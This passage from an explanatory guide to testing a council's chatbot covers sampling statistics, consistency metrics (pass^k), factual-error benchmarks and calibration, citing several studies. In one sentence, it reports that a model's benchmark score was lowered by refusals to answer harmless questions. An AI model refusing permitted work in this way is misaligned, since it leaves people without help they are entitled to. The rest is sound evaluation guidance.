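Real cases usually lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians make a rough adjustment using the number of questions in each group, $m$, and the correlation between results within a group, $\rho$:

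$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the 20 questions are worth about eight independent ones, and the limit is about 31%.

Leaving topics out of the trial can distort its result more, and no adjustment can correct for that. Suppose all 20 questions concerned bins and permits, which make up 60% of enquiries. The trial puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate for those topics but provides no evidence about the other 40% of enquiries. In the worst case, the chatbot answers all of those wrongly and its overall error rate is about 48%. That is unlikely, but the council would be basing that judgement on its general impression of the chatbot rather than on the trial.

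Failures may also cluster within a topic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On a problem about a recipe, 86% of a different model's failures occurred when the ratio included a single cup of water, which the model wrongly converted into teaspoons. The researchers used small models and took the majority answer from several attempts, which removes random slips and makes the failures look more concentrated. Still, a chatbot could plausibly answer correctly about every parking zone except one, and 20 questions that never mention that zone would not reveal the problem.

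Staff who suspect a weak spot can test it heavily, provided that they correct for this afterwards. Suppose they ask 100 questions about carers' permits, which make up 5% of enquiries, and 100 about everything else. The chatbot gets 20 of the first group wrong and one of the second. The raw error rate is 10.5%, but the rate for ordinary enquiries is

$$0.05 \times 20\% + 0.95 \times 1\% \approx 2\%.$$

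Kim and colleagues automated a similar approach. Their program learned which numbers tended to cause failures, tested those more often and reweighted the results. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer attempts than random sampling for an equally precise estimate.

In reliability engineering, a system's operational profile is the mix of demands it faces. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, have no fixed profile because users can ask them for anything. A council, however, can approximate its chatbot's profile reasonably well from last year's enquiries. The sample will need updating after launch, since residents may ask a chatbot things they would never have put in an email.

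### When one error matters more than a clean run

Some errors are so serious that one is enough to fail the chatbot. If the council requires that the chatbot never invent an extension to an appeal deadline, one confirmed case breaks that rule, but 20 answers without one are weak evidence that the chatbot follows it. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. The airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues also keep their safety measures out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

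An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong library closing time, is less decisive. A chatbot with a 1% error rate will sometimes make a mistake in 20 questions, so one mistake wouldn't show that its error rate is above 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much each result should change a tester's mind. The paper is about tests that try to provoke harmful answers, but the arithmetic applies to any kind of error.

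Suppose the council wants to know whether the error rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 20 is only 1.1 times as likely at the lower rate, so it barely helps distinguish the two. Exactly one error is 1.8 times as likely at the higher rate. A single error in a short trial is therefore stronger evidence than a clean run, though neither is strong.

In a long test, by contrast, a single error can count in the chatbot's favour. A chatbot with a 1% error rate would make about five errors in 520 questions. A run with no errors is nearly 14 times as likely at the lower error rate as at 1%, and a run with one error is almost seven times as likely. The council can therefore forgive one minor error in a long test without lowering its standards. It can't excuse a grave error this way, because its standard for grave errors is not an average rate.

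Random questions are a poor way to look for grave errors that occur once in a thousand enquiries, since it takes about 3,000 clean answers to support a claim that the rate is that low. Questions that bad chatbots tend to get wrong are far more efficient. Kaur gives the example of a test that 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones would fail. One pass on that test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from random prompts, if the aim is to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The council's own questions won't separate chatbots so sharply, but ten questions about missed deadlines and mistaken appeals will probably reveal more about grave errors than a few hundred about bins.

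### The same average with different failures

So far, $p$ has been an average over all enquiries. Two chatbots with the same average can behave very differently when several residents ask the same thing. If a chatbot answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and each attempt is independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average of } 1-(1-p_i)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \text{average of } p_i^k.$$

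The table compares three invented chatbots that all have an average accuracy of 97%.

| How the chatbot fails | Solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4) | Solved all four times (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|
| It gets every question right 97% of the time | over 99.99% | 88.5% |
| It always gets 97% of questions right and always gets 3% wrong | 97% | 97% |
| It always gets 90% of questions right and gets the other 10% right 70% of the time | 99.9% | 92.4% |

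Staff can't distinguish these chatbots by asking each question once, however many questions they use. In all three cases, a randomly chosen question has a 3% chance of a wrong answer, so 100 questions will produce about three errors. Staff can distinguish them by repeating the questions. If they ask each of the 100 questions four times, the first chatbot will get 11 or 12 of them wrong at least once, while the second will get the same three wrong every time.

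A resident who asks one question faces a 3% risk with any of these chatbots, but with the first and third, neighbours with identical permits could get conflicting advice.

The difference also affects what the council can do about the errors. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that always fails on the same identifiable tasks is safer to deploy than one that fails unpredictably, because its operators can fix those failures or add safeguards. If the chatbot always misstates the rules for carers' permits, the council can send those enquiries to an officer. It cannot do this if any answer might be wrong. But a consistent error that nobody has found will mislead every resident who asks, so consistent failure is only preferable if the council looks for it.

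### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of this kind of consistency on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

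The researchers identified 23 basic skills from social-media posts about silly mistakes by leading models. They then wrote new questions that were easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a failure look absurd. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong.

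This produced 315 families. Four people attempted each original question without a calculator or other aids. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four solved the original question, and another 115 because of ambiguous questions, faulty answer keys and similar problems. People answered the remaining original questions correctly 90.8% of the time.

Each model attempted every question six times, with no web search or other tools. If it got question $j$ right in $c_j$ of the six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six would all be right is the number of ways to choose four correct attempts, divided by the number of ways to choose any four. Family pass^4 multiplies this chance across the four questions:

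$$\text{family pass}^4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Each family's score is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the family's four questions four times. The published score is the average over the 136 families.

A single wrong answer lowers family pass^4 sharply. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from six. If one attempt was wrong, only five of those choices avoid it, so the question scores one-third. A model that answers three questions correctly every time and gets one attempt wrong on the fourth has 23 of 24 answers right, but its family pass^4 is 33%. If it gets one attempt wrong on each of two questions, the score is 11%.

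The table gives results for eight of the models at their highest tested reasoning settings.

| Model | Right on a single try | pass^4 on one question | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
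| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires all 16 answers in a family of questions to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Some of that increase is arithmetic, because small differences in accuracy compound over 16 answers. Refusals to answer harmless questions also lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points.

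Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. This test of ability is generous, since a model that always gets one variant wrong still passes if it answers any of the other three correctly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

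GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have failed mostly on the same questions each time. It solved 97.9% of questions at least once in four attempts and 97.5% all four times, so its results hardly varied between attempts. The remaining 2% or so is about 11 questions. If most of them were in different families, they would explain nearly all of its 7.6-point shortfall. If its errors had instead been spread evenly across all its attempts, its family pass^4 would have been only about 70%.

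The variants exposed failures that repeating the original question would have missed. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Results within a family had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20, so four versions of a question provided nearly as much information as three independent questions. If the council's questions behaved similarly, 20 questions in groups of four would provide about as much information as 12 to 16 independent ones. Rewording questions therefore usefully extends a test, but it can't cover topics the test leaves out.

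### How far the exam applies to residents' questions

These scores are not everyday error rates, because the researchers deliberately selected questions that models had failed. That would make almost any model look worse than on a random sample of enquiries. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so they weren't in the panels used to select questions, but they may share the weaknesses of earlier models.

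The exam's content is also far from council business. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. The top nine models had family pass^4 scores of 83–97% on text-only families and 64–89% on families with pictures. A text chatbot would avoid most of the visual errors unless residents could upload photographs of their penalty notices. But the exam didn't require models to find the right document or deal with a confused follow-up question, and either task could cause errors that these scores don't measure.

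The exact ranking is also somewhat uncertain. With 136 families, the margin of error on GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is 4.3 points. A Google model marked all the answers, including those from Google's own models, though an audit with a Claude model found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable. People attempted each original question once and never saw the variants, so nobody knows what a person would score on family pass^4.

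When the researchers reduced how much GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned before answering, its single-try accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its family pass^4 fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed. A supplier that lowers the reasoning setting to save money might therefore make a chatbot much less consistent without much affecting its single-try accuracy, so the council should ask which setting it will get and test that one.

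### Has consistency kept pace with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues looked for a trend across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, introduced technical faults and asked models how confident they were.

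Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and how well models predict their own success, improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the research tasks. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' results vary more because these models can approach a task in more ways.

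Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models are far from perfect, and that two equally accurate ones can still fail in very different ways. They are answering the objection that the problem will disappear as models improve, and they accept its premise that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent.

Humanity's First Exam gives some support to the optimists. GPT-6 Astra solved 98.0% of the questions at least once in four attempts and 94.9% all four times, a gap of 3.1 percentage points. The gap was 0.4 points for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and it shrank from 9.2 points to 3.8 between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. None of these models was in the earlier study, so progress may have sped up since then. But the exam consists of short, self-contained questions, whereas the earlier study used long tasks with many steps where a model could go wrong. The evidence for recent improvement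 is therefore stronger for a chatbot that only answers simple enquiries than for one that also issues permits or refunds.

The airline benchmark in the earlier study originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. Accuracy rose considerably when Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. In a council test that allows one or two errors in several hundred questions, a few mistakes in the answer key could change the result, so a second officer should check the key before testing starts.

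### Dividing the effort between questions and repeats

The formula for clean runs also applies to repeats of a single question. If a chatbot gets a question right four times out of four, it could still get it wrong up to 53% of the time. Six correct answers out of six reduce that limit to 39%, and 20 out of 20 reduce it to 13.9%. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs in one answer in ten must ask the question 29 times. This roughly agrees with *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which found that estimates of a model's failure rate on a given prompt stabilized after about 20 to 50 attempts.

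Few councils could afford that many repeats for every question, and for measuring average accuracy they would be wasteful. Suppose staff have time to mark 300 answers. The standard error, or typical random error, of their accuracy estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_b}{n} + \frac{V_w}{nk}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $k$ is the number of times they ask each one, $V_b$ is the variance between questions and $V_w$ is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Extra repeats shrink only the second term, while extra questions shrink both.

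For the chatbot that always fails on the same 3% of questions, asking 300 different questions gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Asking 60 questions five times each gives about 2.2 points, because repeating a question always gives the same result. For the chatbot that has a 97% chance of getting each question right, both plans give about 1 point. If the council wants only the average, it should ask as many different questions as it can. It needs repeats to find out whether the errors are fixed or random.

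A reasonable test would have separate parts for these purposes. Staff could draw 300 past enquiries at random and ask each one once, in a new chat. If all the answers were right, that would be enough to support a claim of less than 1% error. They could then take 40 of those enquiries, write three more versions of each and ask every version four times, producing 640 answers. This would copy the structure of Google DeepMind's exam without selecting questions for difficulty. Finally, they could write ten questions that might provoke a grave error and ask each one 30 times.

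The whole test comes to 1,240 answers. Software could send the questions, ideally through the chat window residents use, since apps can be less consistent than the API. At two minutes per answer, an officer would need about 41 hours to mark them all. That is much more work than reading 20 answers, but it is only about a week of one person's time for a service that would answer 30,000 enquiries a year.

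## Testing for factual errors

Judges in the imitation test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and OpenAI's human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57–63% of cases, depending on the comparison. But the model had already made many errors on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), it answered 62.5% of them correctly and 37.1% incorrectly.

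SimpleQA consists of thousands of questions that each have a single correct answer, as News Minimalist's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 claims fewer hallucination errors* explains. OpenAI made them hard on purpose. For most of them, it required that one of its earlier models had answered incorrectly, so a model will probably make far more errors on SimpleQA than on the questions people usually ask. OpenAI also wanted answers that don't change over time, which makes marking easier but leaves out facts like the price of a permit, which a council might update every April.

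The same model can have very different error rates on different sets of questions. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that GPT-4.5 was wrong 19% of the time on PersonQA, which covers publicly available facts about people. That is about half its error rate on SimpleQA. GPT-4o's rates differed much less, at 52% on PersonQA and 62% on SimpleQA. A buyer therefore can't work out a chatbot's error rate on one set of questions from its rate on another.

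Daswin de Silva, an AI researcher at La Trobe University, told NZCity that this kind of evaluation was "flawed from the start", partly because OpenAI ran it in-house and people mostly use ChatGPT for longer answers. OpenAI accepts that it doesn't know whether accuracy in short answers carries over to long ones. In ChatGPT, GPT-4.5 could also search the web, which might have prevented some errors. These are good reasons not to treat 37% as the model's everyday error rate. The comparison still shows that a chatbot can do very well in conversation despite large gaps in its knowledge.

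### Why people miss the errors

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer. A resident who doesn't know the deadline for appealing a fine can't tell if the chatbot gets it wrong. Council staff are better placed to judge, but when they check a charge, they may be remembering last year's.

The wording of a chatbot's answer gives little indication of whether it is correct. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports on a test in which wrong answers came in the same fluent, authoritative tone as correct ones.

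BeSeenByAI, a company that helps websites appear in chatbots' answers, found 136 company websites that didn't show a price anywhere. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search turned on, what each company charged. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), 78.5% of the answers still gave a price, compared with 96.7% for 50 pages that did show one. Some of those prices may have been right, because the chatbots also used review and comparison sites. But a customer couldn't have told from the answer alone whether the company had published a price.

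It is less clear how often people check. In a survey by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, 86% of people who shop with AI said they verified its recommendation elsewhere before buying, according to Business Journal Daily's *Customers Using AI to Shop but Seeking Verification*. These are self-reports, and someone can check a recommendation without checking every fact behind it. People who check may still be unable to tell whether a claim is true. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) cites a finding that about a third of US adults who get news from chatbots struggle to separate true claims from false ones.

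Judges in a conversational test have even less reason than everyday users to check a chatbot's answers, because a wrong answer won't make them waste money or miss a deadline. A test for factual errors therefore needs someone to look up the right answers.

### Full Fact's test of civic questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published such a test in October 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the charity's fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some of the questions were simple factual queries, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

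Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested. They were probably ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five that TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* named in its coverage of a chatbot test that month. Asking five models the same 22 questions every day for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, but they would cover only those 22 questions.

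The fact checkers used five criteria. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Criterion | What the fact checkers looked for | How the council's chatbot might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that reflect the evidence | It describes a discount that doesn't exist. |
| Transparency | Good sources, and openness about uncertainty and limitations | It states a planning rule without linking to it. |
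| Timeliness | Current information, and awareness that its knowledge may be stale | It quotes last year's permit fee. |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer over time and in different wordings | It gives two neighbours different appeal deadlines. |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on questions important to democracy, without spreading misinformation | It repeats a rumour about who can vote in a local election. |

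The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none of them repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current. They also did not consistently attribute claims to sources, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

Several models also gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These answers can be hard to mark because they may be accurate in Scotland but wrong in England. The council faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If its chatbot quotes the neighbouring council's parking rules, an officer who searches for the quoted sentence will find it on an official website and may mark the answer correct.

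Two months earlier, in August, Full Fact (2026) had reached a more negative conclusion using different questions, which asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, in some cases even after the charity had published a correction. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in that trial. Chatbots may find little reliable coverage of a viral fake, whereas voter ID rules are on government websites.

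### News and voting

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) supported a larger test of news questions. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers asked each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's reporting from six BBC regional services. The questions covered details such as exact figures and named sources. The chatbots got 1,497 of 12,600 answers wrong, or about 12%. The best three were right 94–96% of the time.

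Those scores depend partly on the multiple-choice format. Accuracy was 16–17 percentage points lower in a parallel test without answer options. The lower scores are more relevant to the council because residents ask about permit prices without offering possible answers.

Most of the errors started with the search. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot didn't find relevant enough material. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the same subject with different facts and answered from that. For example, one question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. That answer may have been defensible even though it didn't match the answer key. When the chatbots found the right page, they almost always gave the right answer, so the council could probably prevent many errors by checking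 which documents its chatbot can search.

Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 79.3% in Hindi and 88.9–91.3% in the other five services. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have widened the gap. Still, a council whose residents write in several languages should test the chatbot in each one.

The researchers then made one detail false in some of the questions, such as who had said something. Four leading chatbots that had scored 88–96% under normal conditions now scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered more questions correctly, because its search often found the right facts anyway. Council staff who ask questions containing a mistake should therefore record separately whether the chatbot corrected the mistake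 and whether its advice was right.

Questions about how to vote are closer to the council's work. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study by Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers put real voters' questions to seven AI services. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. At the same rates, the council's 30,000 annual enquiries would produce about 4,200 wrong answers, including about 1,800 that could mislead a resident.

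Error rates varied widely around the average. On voting questions, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If the figures are right, a short trial by staff who knew the answers could have exposed an error rate as high as Claude's. A chatbot that is wrong one time in three has almost no chance of answering 20 such questions correctly, though one that is wrong one time in ten might do so.

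### The 57% error rate in finance

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026) reported that AI models made mistakes in 57% of their answers to financial questions. Saturn sells AI tools to financial advice firms, so it benefits if people think general-purpose chatbots give poor advice. It asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, collecting more than 10,000 answers, and left one retired model out of the 57% figure.

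According to Randall, an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Even a fairly knowledgeable model is therefore likely to fail often. Suppose an answer needs five points and a model gets each one right 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all five right only $0.85^5 \approx 44\%$ of the time, close to the 43% pass rate that Saturn found.

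Omissions made up more than half of the failures. Of the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Together these come to about 32% of all answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance for 2.3%, or about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. The 57% failure rate is therefore not the share of answers that contained a false statement.

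Saturn's standard is still reasonable for some questions. An accurate explanation of pension contributions can cost someone money if it leaves out the annual limit. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes pension advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. A Gemini model also wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday wouldn't affect their credit score.

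The pass rate also depended on the tester's mix of easy and hard questions. The models passed 54% of the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% of the hard ones, which combined several tax rules. Some models failed 99% of the harder questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). The average pass rate would have been about 50% with nine easy questions for every hard one, and 33% with equal numbers of each.

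Free models also failed more often than paid ones, 63% of the time compared with 49%. The best performer, a paid version of Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time. Randall doesn't report whether the models could search the web, which would help with tax limits that change every year. But few failures involved outdated guidance, so web access probably wouldn't have prevented most of them.

### The 86% figure for shopping

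That same month, Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported on a test by Product.ai, whose business is checking product claims. Product.ai put 220 shopping questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) explains that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, meaning that answers contradicted each other on some easily checked detail. Cawley presents this figure as how often chatbots were wrong about shopping, which it does not measure.

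When two chatbots give different prices for a laptop, at least one of them is probably wrong, but the other may be right. Collecting more answers also creates more opportunities for a conflict. Suppose eight services each give the right price 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them gets a particular price wrong is

$$1 - 0.85^8 \approx 73\%.$$

Nearly three-quarters of the questions would then produce a conflict, even though 85% of the individual answers were correct. Product.ai found the same accuracy when it compared 913 price answers with the current listed price. The median error was $300, so a 15% error rate is bad enough for someone buying a mattress, but it is far below 86%.

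Two answers can differ and both be correct. BeSeenByAI checked by hand all 38 disagreements between chatbots that its price study had flagged. Only 16 were clear errors by a chatbot, which gave the wrong figure for the right company in ten cases and described a different company with the same name in six. Of the rest, 17 compared different plans or billing periods, four involved effectively identical prices, and one was the researchers' own mistake. If the council's chatbot gives one resident a monthly permit price and another a yearly price, staff should check whether both are correct before counting a mistake.

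The chatbots disagreed about six times less often when a company's website clearly showed the price. The finding is plausible, although BeSeenByAI sells help with this problem and so has a commercial interest. Before blaming the model, a council officer can check whether the permit charges appear as ordinary text on the website or only in a scanned leaflet.

The table shows how much the questions and the marking differed between these tests.

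| Test | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 only | Hard questions with fixed answers | Wrong answers | 37% |
| Stanford HAI, news | Multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC reports | Wrong choices | 12% |
| Dewey Square Group, voting | Real voters' questions about logistics | Outdated or inaccurate answers | 13.9% |
| Saturn, finance | Easy to complex questions about money | Answers with any required point wrong or missing | 57% |
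| Product.ai, prices | Questions with a checkable price | Prices that didn't match the current listing | 15% |
| Product.ai, conflicts | 220 shopping questions | Questions on which answers contradicted each other | 86% |

### Writing the reference answers

The council can choose its questions and marking rules to suit the decision it must make. Past enquiries are again the best source of questions. Which?, the British consumer organisation, similarly put 40 common consumer questions to six AI tools and assessed the answers. After drawing a random sample of past enquiries, staff could add questions about rules that changed recently or vary from street to street, since Full Fact found weaknesses on similar points. They should report the results for these added questions separately.

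An officer should write a reference answer to each question before anyone sees the chatbot's reply. Otherwise, a fluent reply may persuade the officer that a missing point wasn't important. The reference answer should include the source of each fact, the date the officer checked it and the date the rule takes effect.

Suppose a resident writes "how long have i got to fight this ticket". The officer might note that the deadline depends on whether the notice came by post or was on the windscreen, that the period starts on a particular date, and that an appeal needs the notice number. The officer would then decide which points an answer must contain. The deadline and its starting date are essential. The notice number is useful but not essential, because the appeal form will ask for it. This avoids the main problem with Saturn's headline figure, which combines false statements with omissions.

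### Marking claims and citations

An answer may contain several claims, so staff should mark each one as correct, false, outdated or unsupported. They should then note any missing essential points and decide whether the answer as a whole would lead the resident to do the right thing.

Marking claims and marking whole answers can give very different results. Suppose 100 answers contain five claims each, and 25 of the 500 claims are wrong, so 95% of the claims are accurate. If the errors fall in 25 different answers, only 75% of the answers are free of errors, but if they are concentrated in five answers, 95% are. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy in either case, so the council should ask whether a figure refers to claims or answers.

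An officer should mark citations separately, opening each link to check that the page exists, belongs to the right council, is up to date and supports the sentence next to it. An irrelevant link beside a correct claim may do no immediate harm, but the resident can't use it to confirm the claim. It is more dangerous when a wrong claim links to the council's own website, because the link makes the claim look official. In BeSeenByAI's study, about a third of the answers didn't cite the company's own website. The officer should look more closely at any answer about the council's charges that relies on another organisation's page.

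### Repeating the questions on different days

Repeating a question several times in an afternoon shows how much the answer varies by chance. Repeating it over several weeks can also reveal changes in the model, the documents it searches or the rules themselves. Full Fact asked its questions daily for this reason.

The council should run part of its test over a period when its charges change. If permit fees rise on 1 April, staff could ask the chatbot about them every day from mid-March to late April, saving the date and full text of each answer. They would also need two reference answers, because the correct fee changes on 1 April.

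An average can hide errors that follow a fee change. If the chatbot answers correctly on 65 of 70 days, its accuracy is about 93%. But if the five days of wrong answers come straight after the change, every resident who asks in that period will get the old price, and that may be when most of them ask. Staff should therefore also report how long the chatbot took to start giving the new price. If they can't wait for a real change, they could alter a fee in a test copy of the website and measure how long the chatbot takes to give the new one.

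### Using two markers

Two officers should mark the answers independently, without knowing which supplier or version produced them. It isn't enough to report how often they agree, because two people who mark nearly everything as correct will agree most of the time by chance. A common measure that corrects for this is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the officers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

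Suppose each officer marks 180 of 200 answers as correct, and they agree on 180 answers overall, or 90%. Chance alone would produce agreement of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$, so kappa is only $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$. Both officers marked the same ten answers wrong, and each marked another ten wrong that the other accepted. Depending on how the council settled those 20 disagreements, it could report an error rate anywhere from 5% to 15%.

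The officers should discuss these 20 answers with a colleague who knows the service, but keep a record of their original marks. Some disagreements will turn out to be slips. Others may arise because the council's rules are ambiguous, for example about whether a carer who visits twice a week qualifies for a permit. No chatbot answer can then be reliably right, so the council should clarify the rule or have the chatbot pass those enquiries to staff.

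## Testing for overconfidence

A wrong answer does less harm if the chatbot warns the resident that it may be wrong. Suppose a blunt chatbot and a cautious one each give the correct appeal deadline 90 times out of 100. The blunt one states every deadline as a fact. The cautious one adds "I'm not certain this applies to notices sent by post, so please check with the parking office" to eight of its ten wrong answers and five of its correct ones. Ten residents who use the blunt chatbot get a wrong deadline with no warning, compared with two who use the cautious one. An officer who checked only whether the deadlines were correct would give both chatbots 90%.

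Chatbots can also show doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asked two versions of Google's Gemini thousands of factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro got 56% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55%, but the company's scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro got about 40% wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro only about 22%. The newer model knew about as much as the older one but declined to answer far more often instead of guessing.

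### Measuring calibration

To measure overconfidence, a tester needs to know how confident the chatbot was in each answer and whether the answer was right. The tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use a standard summary of these gaps called the expected calibration error:

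$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $M$ is the number of bands, $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence and $\text{acc}_m$ is their accuracy. The formula averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The table shows the calculation for 200 invented answers from the council's chatbot.

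| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 120 | 95% | 108 | 90% | 5 | 3.00 |
| 60–80% | 50 | 75% | 30 | 60% | 15 | 3.75 |
| 40–60% | 30 | 55% | 18 | 60% | 5 | 0.75 |

The last column adds up to a calibration error of 7.5 percentage points. The chatbot is overconfident in the top two bands and slightly underconfident in the lowest one. The formula ignores the direction of the errors, so the council should keep the table as well as the total. It should also allow for chance, because with only 30 answers in a band, accuracy typically varies by about 9 points. The 5-point gap in the lowest band is therefore very weak evidence of underconfidence.

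A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful warnings. This chatbot was right 78% of the time. If it had claimed 78% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but residents couldn't have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

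### Three ways to read confidence

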